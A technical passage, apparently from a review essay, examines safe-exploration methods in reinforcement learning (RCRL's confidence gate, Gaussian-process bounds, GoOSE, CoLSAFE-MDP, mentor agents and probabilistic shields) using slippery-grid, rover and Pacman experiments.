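The schedule makes little difference for an action with many trials, because the standard deviation is already small and the bound lies close to the mean whatever the multiplier. The schedule mainly changes the gate's decision on actions with few or no trials, where the uncertainty is greatest.

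The two actions from earlier, one with 1 harm in 10 trials and the other with 166 in 1,000, both have a mean risk of one in six. Under a ceiling of 20%, the well-tried action passes once C falls below 0.89, and the little-tried one only once C falls below 0.09. Between those values the gate permits only the well-tried action, as its designers intended. Below 0.09 it permits both, and the softmax selects between them on reward alone. Mitta and colleagues criticise agents that consider only expected risk, but after enough visits their own gate also uses only expected risk.

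The relaxation depends on how often the robot has visited the state, not how often it has tried the action. If C(n) were 9/(n + 10), which starts at 0.9, the action in the table would pass once n reached 22, even if the robot had spent all those visits on other actions. C(n) also falls at the same rate whether or not the robot has had accidents in that state, although accidents raise the estimated risk of the actions that caused them.

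If the required confidence depended on how many times the agent had tried the action, it might never fall for a refused action. Counting visits to the state avoids this problem, but the agent then admits the action because time has passed, not because it has learned anything about the action.

A required confidence of 0.29 is less reckless than it sounds in this example, because Cantelli's inequality is so loose here that the belief gives a 79% probability that the action's risk is below 10%. When the required confidence C reaches zero, the gate tests only the mean. Even then, an action with a small one-step risk has more than half of its posterior probability below that mean, because these beliefs have a long tail towards higher values. This depends on the particular beliefs, since Cantelli's inequality itself guarantees only a probability of at least C, which guarantees nothing when C is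 zero.

The schedule is also safe only with Cantelli's inequality, whose multiplier can't become negative, so the bound never falls below the mean. A designer might reasonably keep the schedule but replace the inequality with the exact quantile of the belief, which needs fewer trials. The bound would then drop below the mean and approach zero as C fell. The action with 1 harm in 10 trials has a 30% posterior probability of a risk under 10%, so a gate using the exact quantile and a 10% ceiling would permit it once C fell to 0.30. RCRL's gate would refuse it at every value of C because its mean risk is 16.7%, which is above the ceiling.

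A required confidence below one half can change which end of the interval the gate uses. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) presents an algorithm that judges safety by the optimistic end in order to search large spaces efficiently. Its analysis permits this only when the required probability of safety is below 0.5, and otherwise the algorithm goes back to the cautious end. The paper justifies the optimism by arguing that in many applications a fair share of the options is safe even under random search, which would be a bold assumption about an untested machine near people.

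### Multipliers that stay fixed or grow

In safe exploration with Gaussian processes, the theoretical confidence multiplier β in the bounds μ(x) ± β σ(x) moves in the opposite direction, growing as the agent collects measurements.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain that the posterior standard deviation is not enough by itself because it measures uncertainty at one point, whereas the safety proofs need every bound to hold at every point and at every time. With β = 3 and an accurate belief, a one-sided bound has about a 0.13% chance of failing at any given point. If the agent checked 1,000 points and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong bound would be about 74%. Correlation between errors at neighbouring points lowers this figure, but a gate selects the points that appear safe, so it tends to pick the ones whose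 bounds are wrong.

A common choice that makes all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ is

β_t = B + R √(2(γ_(t−1) + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B is a limit on how much the true function varies, as measured by the kernel, and R describes the size of the noise. γ_(t−1) is the most information that t − 1 measurements could provide about the function, so it increases as the agent takes more measurements. With B = 2, R = 1 and δ = 5%, β is 4.8 when γ is 0, 7.3 when γ is 10 and 8.9 when γ is 20. The intervals can still narrow, because σ(x) shrinks near the measurements, usually by more than β grows.

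Turchetta and colleagues add a rule that stops a growing β from undoing earlier progress. At each point the agent keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound it has computed so far, so its interval never widens. If all the bounds hold simultaneously, every earlier bound is still valid and the agent can keep the tightest ones. This rule would not work for RCRL, because each of its bounds holds only with a certain probability given the data at that moment, and later harms have to be able to raise the bound.

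Growing multipliers are hard to use in practice. According to Fiedler and colleagues, the standard bounds can be so cautious that they prevent all exploration, and B is very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this type, and of its variants used a rule of thumb instead and so lost the theoretical guarantee. Turchetta and colleagues' fixed value of 3 is one such rule. Fiedler and colleagues replace γ with a quantity that the agent can compute from its actual measurements, and report that the resulting intervals are often not much wider than those from the usual rules of thumb. The designer still has to supply B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that an invalid value of B led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments.

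### Greedy only when it is safe

In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2020) raise the required confidence over time and prove that the agent still learns nearly as fast as possible. The agent repeatedly chooses an option, called an arm, and receives a noisy reward. Each arm is a list of numbers, such as the doses in a mixture of treatments, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The agent knows one baseline arm whose expected reward is at least b0. The designer sets a safety threshold b somewhat below b0, and at each stage t the expected reward of the chosen arm must be at least b with probability 1 − δ_t or more.

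Khezeli and Bitar call their algorithm Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation (SEGE). At each stage it estimates the weights and finds the greedy arm, the one that would be best if the estimate were correct. It plays this arm only if both the lower confidence bound on the arm's expected reward is at least b and the amount of information gathered meets a threshold that grows with the square root of t. SEGE uses frequentist confidence sets, but its rule has the same form as a Bayesian gate.

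If either condition fails, SEGE plays a mixture of a safe arm and a random one, so it still gathers information. The safe arm is the baseline at first. Later it can be the arm with the highest lower bound, if that bound is at least b0. The weight on the random arm is small enough that mixing it in lowers expected reward by at most b0 − b. In the simulation, b0 is 2.24 and b is 80% of that, so b0 − b is 0.448. No two arms can differ by more than 2 in expected reward, so the random arm gets a weight of 0.448/2, or 22.4%.

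The simulation permits an error probability of δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²) at stage t, with δ = 0.1. The required confidence rises from 93.9% at the first stage to 99.94% at the tenth and 99.9994% at the hundredth, and the permitted errors over all stages add up to at most 10%. The multiplier on the uncertainty rises from about 4.0 at the first stage to 6.7 at the hundredth and 8.6 at the ten-thousandth. The set of safe arms still expands, because the uncertainty falls faster than the multiplier grows. Khezeli and Bitar prove that if the permitted error shrinks no faster than an exponential in √t, the total reward lost through learning over T stages grows no faster than √T log T, which is close to the best possible rate of √T.

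This result is compatible with the reason Mitta and colleagues give for relaxing C, because safe trials reveal different things in the two settings. In the linear model, every arm's value depends on the same few weights, so experiments close to the baseline gradually reveal the value of distant arms the learner has never played. In RCRL, the agent holds a separate belief about each action in each square. Moving right reveals nothing about moving up, so the agent has to lower its standard or rely on the fallback before it can learn about a refused action. The linear model loses this advantage if the true relationship is not linear.

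### Who sets the ceiling, and on what grounds

A person sets the risk limit before learning starts in all of these methods except the one that tunes its own risk level. Data can show how risky an action is, but not how much risk is acceptable.

Sometimes the threshold is based on an engineering limit, such as the slope limit for the Mars rover. Khezeli and Bitar base theirs on existing practice. In a clinical trial, the baseline would be the best combination of treatments known so far. They argue that prescribing anything that may leave the patient worse off would be unethical, so b should be very close to b0. It still has to be below b0, because if the two were equal, the random arm would have a weight of zero and the learner could not explore around the baseline.

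RCRL offers less guidance. Mitta and colleagues define Φmax as the greatest risk the agent should be prepared to take, and they test ceilings of 33%, 1% and 0.33% without tying any to a level of harm that someone would accept. When the agent learns badly with one combination of prior and ceiling, they explain that the ceiling was too low for the prior. This treats Φmax as a setting to tune until the agent makes progress. If the ceiling is meant to express how much harm is tolerable, it should not depend on how much the agent knows at the start. An agent that can't make progress under such a ceiling needs a better prior or a safer way to collect data.

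A longer horizon also makes the same ceiling Φmax stricter, because the same action has a higher risk over three steps than over two. Mitta and colleagues acknowledge that an improvement they saw with a longer horizon may have come from this effect. The ceiling applies to each decision separately, so many decisions at 1% risk can add up to a large risk over a whole run.

Finally, the designer has to consider how much of the risk is chance that no learning can remove. On the grid, a robot that moves from two squares away from an unsafe square to one directly beside it faces a true two-step risk of 0.96%, because of the 1% slips. A ceiling of 0.33% rules out this move for an agent that knows the floor well, which in effect keeps the robot one square further from danger. A ceiling of 1% allows the move, but the margin is so small that, with C held at 0.9, the robot would need roughly half a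 million trials to bring its bound below 1%.

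## What wide intervals cost and how an agent narrows them

When the gate blocks an action because its risk interval is too wide, it also blocks the trials that would narrow the interval. A harmless action can therefore stay blocked for as long as the agent runs.

RCRL addresses this problem by lowering the required confidence with repeated visits and by using a fallback to choose an action when none passes the gate. Experiments by Mitta and colleagues show the drawbacks of wide intervals and how both remedies can go wrong. Other methods infer the danger of an untried place from measurements nearby, leave the first trials to a mentor, or weigh what the agent would learn from a trial against the harm it might do.

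### Three priors on the slippery grid

Mitta and colleagues ran the test with the five actions described earlier and again with nine, adding the four diagonal moves. Their three priors give the intended result a count of 1 (uninformative), 12 (middle) or 96 (accurate). With five actions, the accurate prior's mean matches the true slip rate. The baseline was Q-learning with a penalty for harm and no gate.

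Most runs lasted 500 attempts, or episodes. Mitta and colleagues extended some to 1,500 because the agents had not found a good route by episode 500. Since run lengths differ, the last two columns divide the counts by the number of episodes. All figures are averages over 10 agents.

| Actions | Prior and ceiling | Successes | Failures | Episodes | Successes per 100 | Failures per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
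| 5 | Uninformative, 33% | 404.3 | 54.2 | 500 | 80.9 | 10.8 |
| 5 | Uninformative, 1% | 506.0 | 417.9 | 1,500 | 33.7 | 27.9 |
| 5 | Middle, 33% | 424.3 | 32.1 | 500 | 84.9 | 6.4 |
| 5 | Middle, 1% | 384.6 | 0.5 | 500 | 76.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Accurate, 1% | 407.4 | 14.4 | 500 | 81.5 | 2.9 |
| 5 | Accurate, 0.33% | 421.3 | 1.1 | 500 | 84.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Q-learning | 414.6 | 990.5 | 1,500 | 27.6 | 66.0 |
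| 9 | Uninformative, 33% | 299.1 | 173.4 | 500 | 59.8 | 34.7 |
| 9 | Uninformative, 1% | 348.9 | 523.2 | 1,500 | 23.3 | 34.9 |
| 9 | Middle, 33% | 444.7 | 38.9 | 500 | 88.9 | 7.8 |
| 9 | Middle, 1% | 17.6 | 14.5 | 500 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 9 | Accurate, 1% | 391.7 | 15.4 | 500 | 78.3 | 3.1 |
| 9 | Accurate, 0.33% | 430.0 | 2.2 | 500 | 86.0 | 0.4 |
| 9 | Q-learning | 367.9 | 1,119.2 | 1,500 | 24.5 | 74.6 |

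The per-episode figures still favour the long runs, because those agents had three times as long to improve. In its first 500 episodes with five actions, Q-learning made almost no crossings.

Cautious agents sometimes learned faster. With five actions, about half of the Q-learning runs never settled on a near-optimal route, and the rest took between 300 and 1,500 episodes. The RCRL agents took between 150 and 300, except for the one with the uninformative prior and the 1% ceiling. Mitta and colleagues explain that entering an unsafe square ends the episode, so the Q-learning agent rarely survived long enough to find the bridge. The RCRL agents saw more of the grid in each episode.

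### Locked in beside danger

With the uninformative prior and five actions, the strict ceiling of 1% led to 27.9 failures per 100 episodes, and the loose ceiling of 33% led to 10.8. The strict setting also produced far fewer crossings, under 30 in the first 500 episodes.

Mitta and colleagues trace much of this to a lock-in effect. When the robot first comes within sight of an unsafe square, its prior puts the estimated risk of every action above 1%, so the fallback takes over. The estimates are all equal, so the fallback picks an action at random. If that action does no harm, its estimated risk drops slightly below that of the others, and the fallback picks it every time from then on. In one run the robot first chose to stay put in a certain square, and did so on every later visit until it slipped off. It spent far more time there than on any other square.

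For a robot beside one unsafe square, with risk counted over a single step, the uninformative prior gives every action a mean risk of one in five. After one harmless "stay", the mean risk of staying falls to one in six, while the other actions remain at one in five. After 95 harmless stays, the mean risk of staying reaches the 1% ceiling, so staying can pass the gate once the required confidence, C(n), has fallen to zero. The other actions still have a mean risk twenty times the ceiling, so the robot can't try them however far C(n) falls.

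The robot may stay stuck even after an accident. If 1 of 10 stays ends in the unsafe square, the mean risk of staying is 2/15, or 13.3%, which is still below 20%. A robot that stays put slips about once in 25 moves, and one slip in four takes it into the unsafe square. When every action was refused, the fallback kept the robot waiting next to that square.

With nine actions, the two ceilings gave nearly the same failure rate, 34.7 and 34.9 per 100 episodes, so the strict ceiling was no longer more dangerous, but it was no safer either. One likely reason is that the loose ceiling admits untried actions much sooner than it does with five actions. The uninformative prior gives each of nine possible results an 11% chance, compared with 20% for each of five. In the one-step example, an untried action is allowed under the 33% ceiling once C falls below 0.83, compared with 0.39 with five actions.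 Since the prior is the same for every direction, the gate would admit a move straight into the unsafe square as soon as it admitted any other untried move.

Mitta and colleagues describe a second problem, which can arise with any prior. If an action's initial mean risk is above the ceiling, the agent may never test it, even if the best route requires that action. They consider this intended behaviour, since any guarantee of safety means leaving some places unexplored. That is a fair defence when the refusal keeps the robot away from danger, but it does not justify the lock-in, where the robot explored less and had more accidents.

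### Safer with the worse prior

At the 1% ceiling with five actions, the robot with the accurate prior entered unsafe squares 14.4 times in 500 episodes, compared with 0.5 times for the robot with the middle prior.

The middle prior puts the chance of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe square at 6.25%, when the true figure is 1%. The accurate prior has the correct figure, so a position beside an unsafe square is roughly acceptable under a 1% ceiling. Mitta and colleagues' visit counts fit this explanation. The robot with the accurate prior regularly used a square directly next to an unsafe one, while the robot with the middle prior went one square further before turning towards the bridge.

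The accurate prior alone would not have been enough for the gate to admit such positions at a high required confidence, because at C = 0.9 the bound on their risk is still 4%. The robot probably entered them once C had fallen so far that the gate was checking little more than the mean. It then often took risks of about 1%, which its ceiling allowed.

The middle prior had a good record, then, because it happened to err on the side of caution. That error also led the robot to make fewer crossings and take about 300 episodes to learn a good route, compared with about 200 for the other. A designer can reduce accidents with less delay in learning by keeping the accurate prior and lowering the ceiling. With the ceiling at 0.33%, the robot with that prior had 1.1 failures and 421.3 successes, and it learned within 150 episodes, faster than under any other setting. But the designers of the test knew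 the true slip rate and wrote it into the prior, which nobody can do for a floor that no robot has crossed.

### How extra directions nearly stopped learning

The middle prior with a 1% ceiling worked well with five actions. With nine actions, the robot crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes and ran out of moves in about 94% of them. It still had 14.5 accidents, nearly one for every crossing. Raising the ceiling to 33% increased crossings to 444.7 and accidents to 38.9.

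The ceiling may have been too low, as Mitta and colleagues suggest, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the robot made 430 crossings with the accurate prior and nine actions under a ceiling three times stricter. The priors may be another reason. Suppose the robot is two squares away from a straight row of unsafe squares and considers an untried move away from them. With five actions, only one wrong result takes it closer, and only one wrong result after that takes it onto an unsafe square. The middle prior gives each a probability of 1/16, so the mean two-step risk is 0.4%, below the ceiling.

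With nine actions, three wrong results take the robot closer, and three more then take it into danger. Each has a probability of 1/20, so the mean risk is (3/20)², or 2.3%, and the gate blocks the move at every required confidence. With the accurate prior, the mean risk is (3/104)², or less than 0.1%. In a narrow passage, the gate would block nearly every action by a robot with the middle prior, and the fallback would keep steering the robot back out. Wide intervals can therefore restrict an agent more when it has more options, even though each option is no more dangerous.

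### Pacman and the missing comparison

Mitta and colleagues also tested RCRL on a version of the video game Pacman, with about ten times as many states. The agent has to eat two pieces of food in a maze while avoiding a ghost that moves towards it 90% of the time and at random otherwise. They used the uninformative prior, a ceiling of 33% and one agent per setting, and stopped each run once more than 75% of all its episodes had succeeded. This took 311 episodes, 77 of them failures, when risk was counted over two steps, and 275 episodes, 68 of them failures, when it was counted over three. Q-learning won none of its 1,500 episodes.

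The stopping rule fixes the failure rate at just under 25% in both runs, so the agent that finishes sooner must have fewer failures. The lower number of failures with three steps is therefore not separate evidence about safety. That leaves only a difference of 36 episodes between two single runs.

These experiments show that RCRL does much better than ungated Q-learning on two small problems. They can't show how much the interval contributes, because no agent in the comparison used a gate based only on mean risk. A comparison with such a gate matters because RCRL goes beyond the mean to account for uncertainty about risk. Both games also restart after every accident, so the agents could learn from hundreds of failures. When harm is permanent, an agent needs a gate so that it doesn't have to learn this way.

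### Certifying new ground from old

An RCRL agent can learn about an action in a given square only by trying it there. If similar places have similar risks, an agent can learn about a place before going there. Turchetta and colleagues use this idea in their 2019 method, Goal Oriented Safe Exploration (GoOSE).

The agent starts in a small set of places known to be safe. Each place z has a safety margin, and the agent has a lower bound l(z) on it. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, another place x must be safe whenever

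l(z) − L × distance(x, z) ≥ 0.

Suppose a rover has measured the slope where it stands as at least 6° below its limit, and slopes change by at most 2° per metre. It can then certify all ground within 3 metres as safe. If more measurements raise the lower bound on that margin to 8°, the certified distance grows to 4 metres, even though the rover has not driven on the new ground. The rover can then drive to the edge of the certified area and measure again, which narrows the interval without any trial above the limit.

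A place that passes this test may still be unsafe to visit, because the rover might have to cross dangerous ground to reach it or might not be able to leave it safely. GoOSE therefore keeps only the places that the agent can reach and return from by a safe path.

The agent also keeps a second, larger set, which it builds from the upper bounds on the margin. This optimistic set contains every place that might still turn out to be safe, so places outside it are not worth further study. The agent uses both sets to guide its search.

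1. An ordinary learning algorithm, which need not know anything about safety, proposes a place from the optimistic set.
2. If the place is already certified, the agent goes there.
3. If not, the agent takes measurements at certified places that could help to settle whether the proposal is safe.
4. It continues until it can certify the proposal or rule it out, and in the second case the algorithm proposes another.

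Step 3 is the main advance over SafeOpt and its successors, which map the boundary of the whole safe region even when the best option lies well inside it. Turchetta and colleagues also let certification spread within a single round. If m places form a chain in which each can be certified from the one before it, the earlier procedure of this kind needs m − 1 rounds to certify them all, while GoOSE needs one.

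How much ground the rover certifies depends heavily on the limit L. If its designers set L at 6° per metre, the rover can certify only 1 metre of ground from its first measurement. If they set L too low, the rover certifies slopes that are too steep, and the mistake may not show up in any of the measurements it has taken so far.

### A cheaper interval and its floor

GoOSE uses Gaussian processes, which become slow to compute as measurements accumulate. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian processes with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, stores running totals for each square of a map. A new measurement changes the totals only for squares within a fixed distance λ, so an update takes the same time however long the agent has been exploring.

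The intervals are frequentist. With probability at least 1 − δ, they contain the true values at all squares and all times together, with no need for a prior. If every measurement within the distance λ has equal weight and there are N of them, the interval extends on either side of the average by

Lλ + (σ/N) √(1 + N) √(2 ln(2S√(1 + N)/δ)),

where σ describes the size of the noise and S is the number of squares. On a test grid of 400 squares, Murali and colleagues set L to 0.08, λ to 1, σ to 0.04 and δ to 5%. The half-width is then 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after 10 and 0.10 after 100.

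The uncertainty in the estimate never falls below 0.08, no matter how much data the agent collects, because the average includes neighbouring squares, whose true values may differ by up to Lλ. If a safe square has a margin smaller than this floor, the agent may never be able to certify it from that square's own measurements. Murali and colleagues suggest letting λ adapt to the data as a possible improvement.

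The agent first explores only to learn which squares are safe. It looks at the certified squares that border a possibly safe but uncertified one, picks the one with the widest interval, and travels there over certified squares. Once all intervals in the certified region are narrow enough, it starts collecting reward and stays within that region. The safety guarantee requires a safe starting set and correct values for L and σ. Movement must be fully predictable, so the agent is uncertain only about what each square is like.

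Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, a Gaussian-process method that also explores first and collects reward afterwards. On artificial grids, both reached similar rewards without a safety violation, but CoLSAFE-MDP ran much faster. On a 40-by-40 map of Martian terrain with a slope limit of 29°, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. CoLSAFE-MDP's learned policy earned a mean reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for SNO-MDP's.

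The main result from Mars is less reliable. Murali and colleagues report 1,979 certified safe states for their method and 674 for the baseline, and conclude that their method finds nearly three times as many. But a 40-by-40 map has only 1,600 squares, and they state that one-sixth of these are unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of different safe squares on that map. The baseline was also a version that stops expanding its safe set early if the best policy already leads inside it, so some of the difference is to be expected.

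The Mars experiment used the same L as the artificial grids. If distance is counted in squares, this L means that a 25° slope can rise to at most just under 29° in the next square. The theorem covers the rover only if the crater's terrain is at least that smooth.

Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which saves computing time, expands the safe set more conservatively and needs more iterations. For a real rover, each iteration means driving somewhere and measuring, which may take far longer than the calculation the method avoids.

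### When the agent may slip on the way

GoOSE and CoLSAFE-MDP assume that an agent arrives where it meant to go. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* drops this assumption. Its robot knows how likely it is to slip in each direction, but has to learn which places are dangerous, using a Gaussian process. It accepts a new place only on three conditions. The place must be safe. The robot must be able to get back from there to its starting region, however it slips on the way. It must also have a way to reach the new place on which every possible slip leaves it somewhere that meets the first two conditions.

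To check that the robot can return safely, the method first finds the places where some action might lead it back and cannot take it out of the safe area. It then removes any place from which a slip could take the robot somewhere without such an action, and repeats the process until there are no more places to remove.

These conditions are stricter than RCRL's ceiling in one respect. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* uses probability for its uncertainty about which places are safe, but it allows no known chance of slipping into an unsafe one. On the slippery grid with five actions, a robot beside an unsafe square has at least a 1% chance of entering it, whichever action it chooses. RCRL can allow that position under a 1% ceiling. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* would rule it out, so if the only passage to the goal ran alongside an unsafe square, the robot would never take it.

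In continuous spaces, where the method can't list every place, it computes an upper bound on danger for the whole spread of points where the robot might end up. It no longer guarantees that the robot can return. The robot should still be safe at each moment with high probability, but it may reach a place from which it can't continue.

When an overly cautious bound leaves the robot stuck, the paper's method also repeatedly multiplies β, the number of standard deviations in the bound, by 0.99, down to a set minimum. Starting from 3, it takes 41 reductions to get below 2, and the confidence at a single point falls from 99.9% to 97.7%. As in RCRL, the robot gains permission without having learned anything. Unlike in RCRL, the robot can report the lower β to its user before it moves, so a person can decide whether the goal is worth the extra risk.

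The same paper shows why the choice of similarity measure matters. In one task, a robot arm must move among containers that look alike but differ in weight and friction, without tipping any of them too far. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* records danger by the robot's position relative to the container, so what the robot learns from one push still applies after the next. Measurements recorded by position on the table would become useless once the container moved. With several containers, the method keeps a separate model for each and uses the most pessimistic bound.

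### Leaving exploration to a mentor

All these methods leave some places unexplored, and the theorem by Cohen and colleagues on destruction and incapacitation suggests that this is unavoidable. An agent whose gate permanently blocks some action gives up the standard of optimality behind that theorem, because meeting it requires trying everything again and again. The standard is still weak, since an agent can meet it by eventually doing as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, even in an inescapable trap. The theorem covers Thompson sampling, a well-known method in which the agent acts for a while as if one environment drawn from its posterior were the true one.

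Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, normally takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs, but sometimes it lets the mentor choose and watches what happens. The probability of handing over depends on how much Mentee expects its beliefs to change from watching the mentor for various lengths of time. Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so this probability falls to zero in the long run. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, provided that Mentee does not plan further and further ahead as time passes.

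Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. Those three all kept exploring until they fell into a trap. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

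Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but this does not prove that Mentee is safe. It may still enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs, if it has generalised badly from what it saw. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never take certain dangerous actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger. Mentee would then have no evidence about those actions, and its rule for choosing actions does not count missing evidence against an action.

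A gate would supply that caution, and a mentor would supply the trials it rules out. If the agent starts from a uniform prior and counts the mentor's trials as its own, 298 harmless trials bring the 95% upper bound on risk below 1%. This assumes that the mentor's trials resemble those the agent would make. A skilled driver who overtakes only when the road is clear provides evidence about overtaking on a clear road, and an agent that ignores the difference between the driver's trials and its own will end up with an interval that is too narrow.

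### Putting a price on information

A gate checks only whether an action is safe enough now, not what the agent would learn from it. Bayes-adaptive planning accounts for that learning by treating the agent's belief as part of its situation. Before acting, the agent considers each possible result, how that result would change its belief, and what it would do next. Information has value in such a plan because it leads to better choices later.

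Cohen and colleagues give a simple example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a one-half probability that this time never comes. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying the second action once at the start, and keeping it only if it gives a reward, is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance of success is so small that another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring.

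The same reasoning can apply to harm. Suppose a robot could use a shortcut that has a 90% chance of being harmless, and otherwise causes an accident on half of all uses. Each use adds 1 to the robot's score and each accident subtracts 30. If the robot could use the shortcut only once, the chance of an accident would be 5% and the expected score would be −0.5, so a planner would reject it. If the robot could use it 100 times, the planner would try it and stop after the first accident. The harmless case adds 90 to the expected score and the dangerous case subtracts 2.8, for a total of about 87.

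A gate that requires 95% confidence that the risk is below a 10% ceiling refuses in both cases, because the robot is only 90% confident. Two harmless uses would raise its confidence to 97%, and there is a 92.5% chance that the first two uses will both be harmless. The gate doesn't account for how close the action is to passing or how often it would be useful.

The planner, however, has to assign harm a finite value, and a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite value. With 100 uses ahead, trying the shortcut is worthwhile as long as the harm from an accident is valued at less than about 900. With 1,000 uses the limit is about 9,000, so the planner would risk an accident ten times as bad just because it could use the shortcut ten times as often. A designer who thinks some harms should not be traded for benefits has a reason to keep the gate, even though it wastes opportunities.

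Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is also infeasible for all but very small problems. On the slippery grid, each move offers five actions with five possible results each, so the number of possible futures grows 25-fold per move and reaches nearly 10 million after five. In their own experiment, Cohen and colleagues had their agents look only six steps ahead and estimate the values from 1,200 random samples.

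A planner can also stay as ignorant as a gated agent if its starting belief is pessimistic enough. Suppose the robot thought the shortcut had only a 10% chance of being harmless. Over 100 possible uses, trying it and giving up after the first accident would be worth about −15, so the robot would never try it. Its belief would never change, even if the shortcut were harmless.

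## Limiting risk over a whole run

The gate checks one action at a time, so a run of only permitted actions can still be very likely to cause harm. If an agent takes 25 actions, each with an independent 10% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%, even though every action met a 10% ceiling.

To keep the total risk of the run to 5%, the designer needs a per-step ceiling c that satisfies

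1 − (1 − c)^25 ≤ 0.05, and therefore c ≤ 1 − 0.95^(1/25), or 0.205%.

This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one harm never exceeds the sum of the individual probabilities, even if the risks are dependent. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this inequality to divide one limit on a whole plan into separate limits on its parts. Dividing a 5% limit equally among 25 steps gives each step a limit of 0.2%. If the risks are independent, the total risk is then at most 4.88%, so this simpler rule is only slightly stricter than necessary.

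The lower ceiling requires much more evidence. With a uniform prior and a required confidence of 95%, an action meets a 10% ceiling after 28 harmless trials but a 0.2% ceiling only after 1,496. A run of 250 steps would need a ceiling of 0.02%, which an action would meet only after nearly 15,000 harmless trials.

### Dividing a risk budget

An even split wastes the budget when most of the danger is in a few steps. Suppose a robot crosses open floor for 24 steps at no risk and then a bridge where its risk is 3%. The total is within the 5% budget, but a ceiling of 0.2% per step stops the robot from crossing the bridge and leaves 4.8 percentage points unused on the open floor. If the designer reserves 3% for the bridge, the robot can cross and still has 2% for the other steps.

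*CENTRY* (2026) describes a model for monitoring AI risk that splits its permitted failure probability evenly, though the paper states that this "need not be efficient". *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) gives a simple way to divide the probability more efficiently for vehicles that must avoid obstacles. A vehicle avoids a four-sided obstacle as long as it stays beyond one of the sides, so the planner can set the other three sides' share of the probability to zero.

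In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) let the planner choose the shares of risk along with the route. In their main example, the passengers of a small aircraft want at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The planner can take more of that risk where a narrow margin saves the most time or fuel. It can do this because it has a model of the aircraft and works out the route in advance. A learning agent may not know there is a bridge until it gets there, so it has to keep track of its risk as it goes.

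### Why a shield needs a memory

A shield blocks any action after which the agent could no longer meet a safety requirement with the required probability. Classical shields tolerate no risk, so they may block almost every action in an environment where actions can go wrong at random. Later shields permit some risk but usually assess an action from the current state alone. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such shields do not cap the total risk over a run. Suppose the limit for a run is 10% and the agent comes to two shortcuts, each with a 6% risk. Either is acceptable alone, but taking both carries a risk of 11.6%, so the shield can permit the second only if the agent did not take the first.

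Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind, even one that remembers the past, can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. In a version of their example, the agent has an equal chance of entering either of two rooms, each room contains an action that is certain to cause harm, and the limit on risk is 50%. The two policies that take the harmful action in only one room meet the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always causes harm. When the agent is in one room, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in the other, so it has to rule out at least one of the two acceptable policies to guarantee the limit.

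A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths the agent did not take. In tests by Heck and colleagues, it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best about those paths. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions in the tests, but its safety guarantee is weaker. Heck and colleagues also build shields from recorded runs, which guarantee that risk stays within the limit and permit much more, but can need many records. All of these shields require the true transition probabilities.

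### The worst of the possible worlds

If the probabilities are unknown, the agent can estimate a range for each one, which gives an interval Markov decision process. Any choice of values within the ranges describes a possible world, as long as the probabilities for each action add up to one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the ranges from a fixed dataset so that the true world is among the possible ones with a chosen confidence. The shield then assumes the worst of these possible worlds.

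The calculation works backwards from the last step, as in RCRL, but it first shifts as much probability as the ranges allow towards the most dangerous next states. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with probability 1% to 5%, to a risky state with probability 2% to 10%, and to a safe one with probability 80% to 97%. The remaining risk from the risky state is 5%. In the worst case, the first two probabilities are 5% and 10%, which leaves 85% for the safe state. The action's risk is then 5% + 10% × 5%, or 5.5%. In the best case, it is 1.1%. A shield that limits worst-case risk to 5% would block the action.

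RCRL adds up variances, so errors about different state-action pairs partly cancel. The robust shield uses the worst-case value of every probability at once, which makes it more cautious when many uncertain steps lie ahead.

### Recomputing the shield during learning

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the ranges while the agent learns. The designer must specify the states, which of them are unsafe, and a transition graph listing every state each action can lead to. The agent estimates only the transition probabilities.

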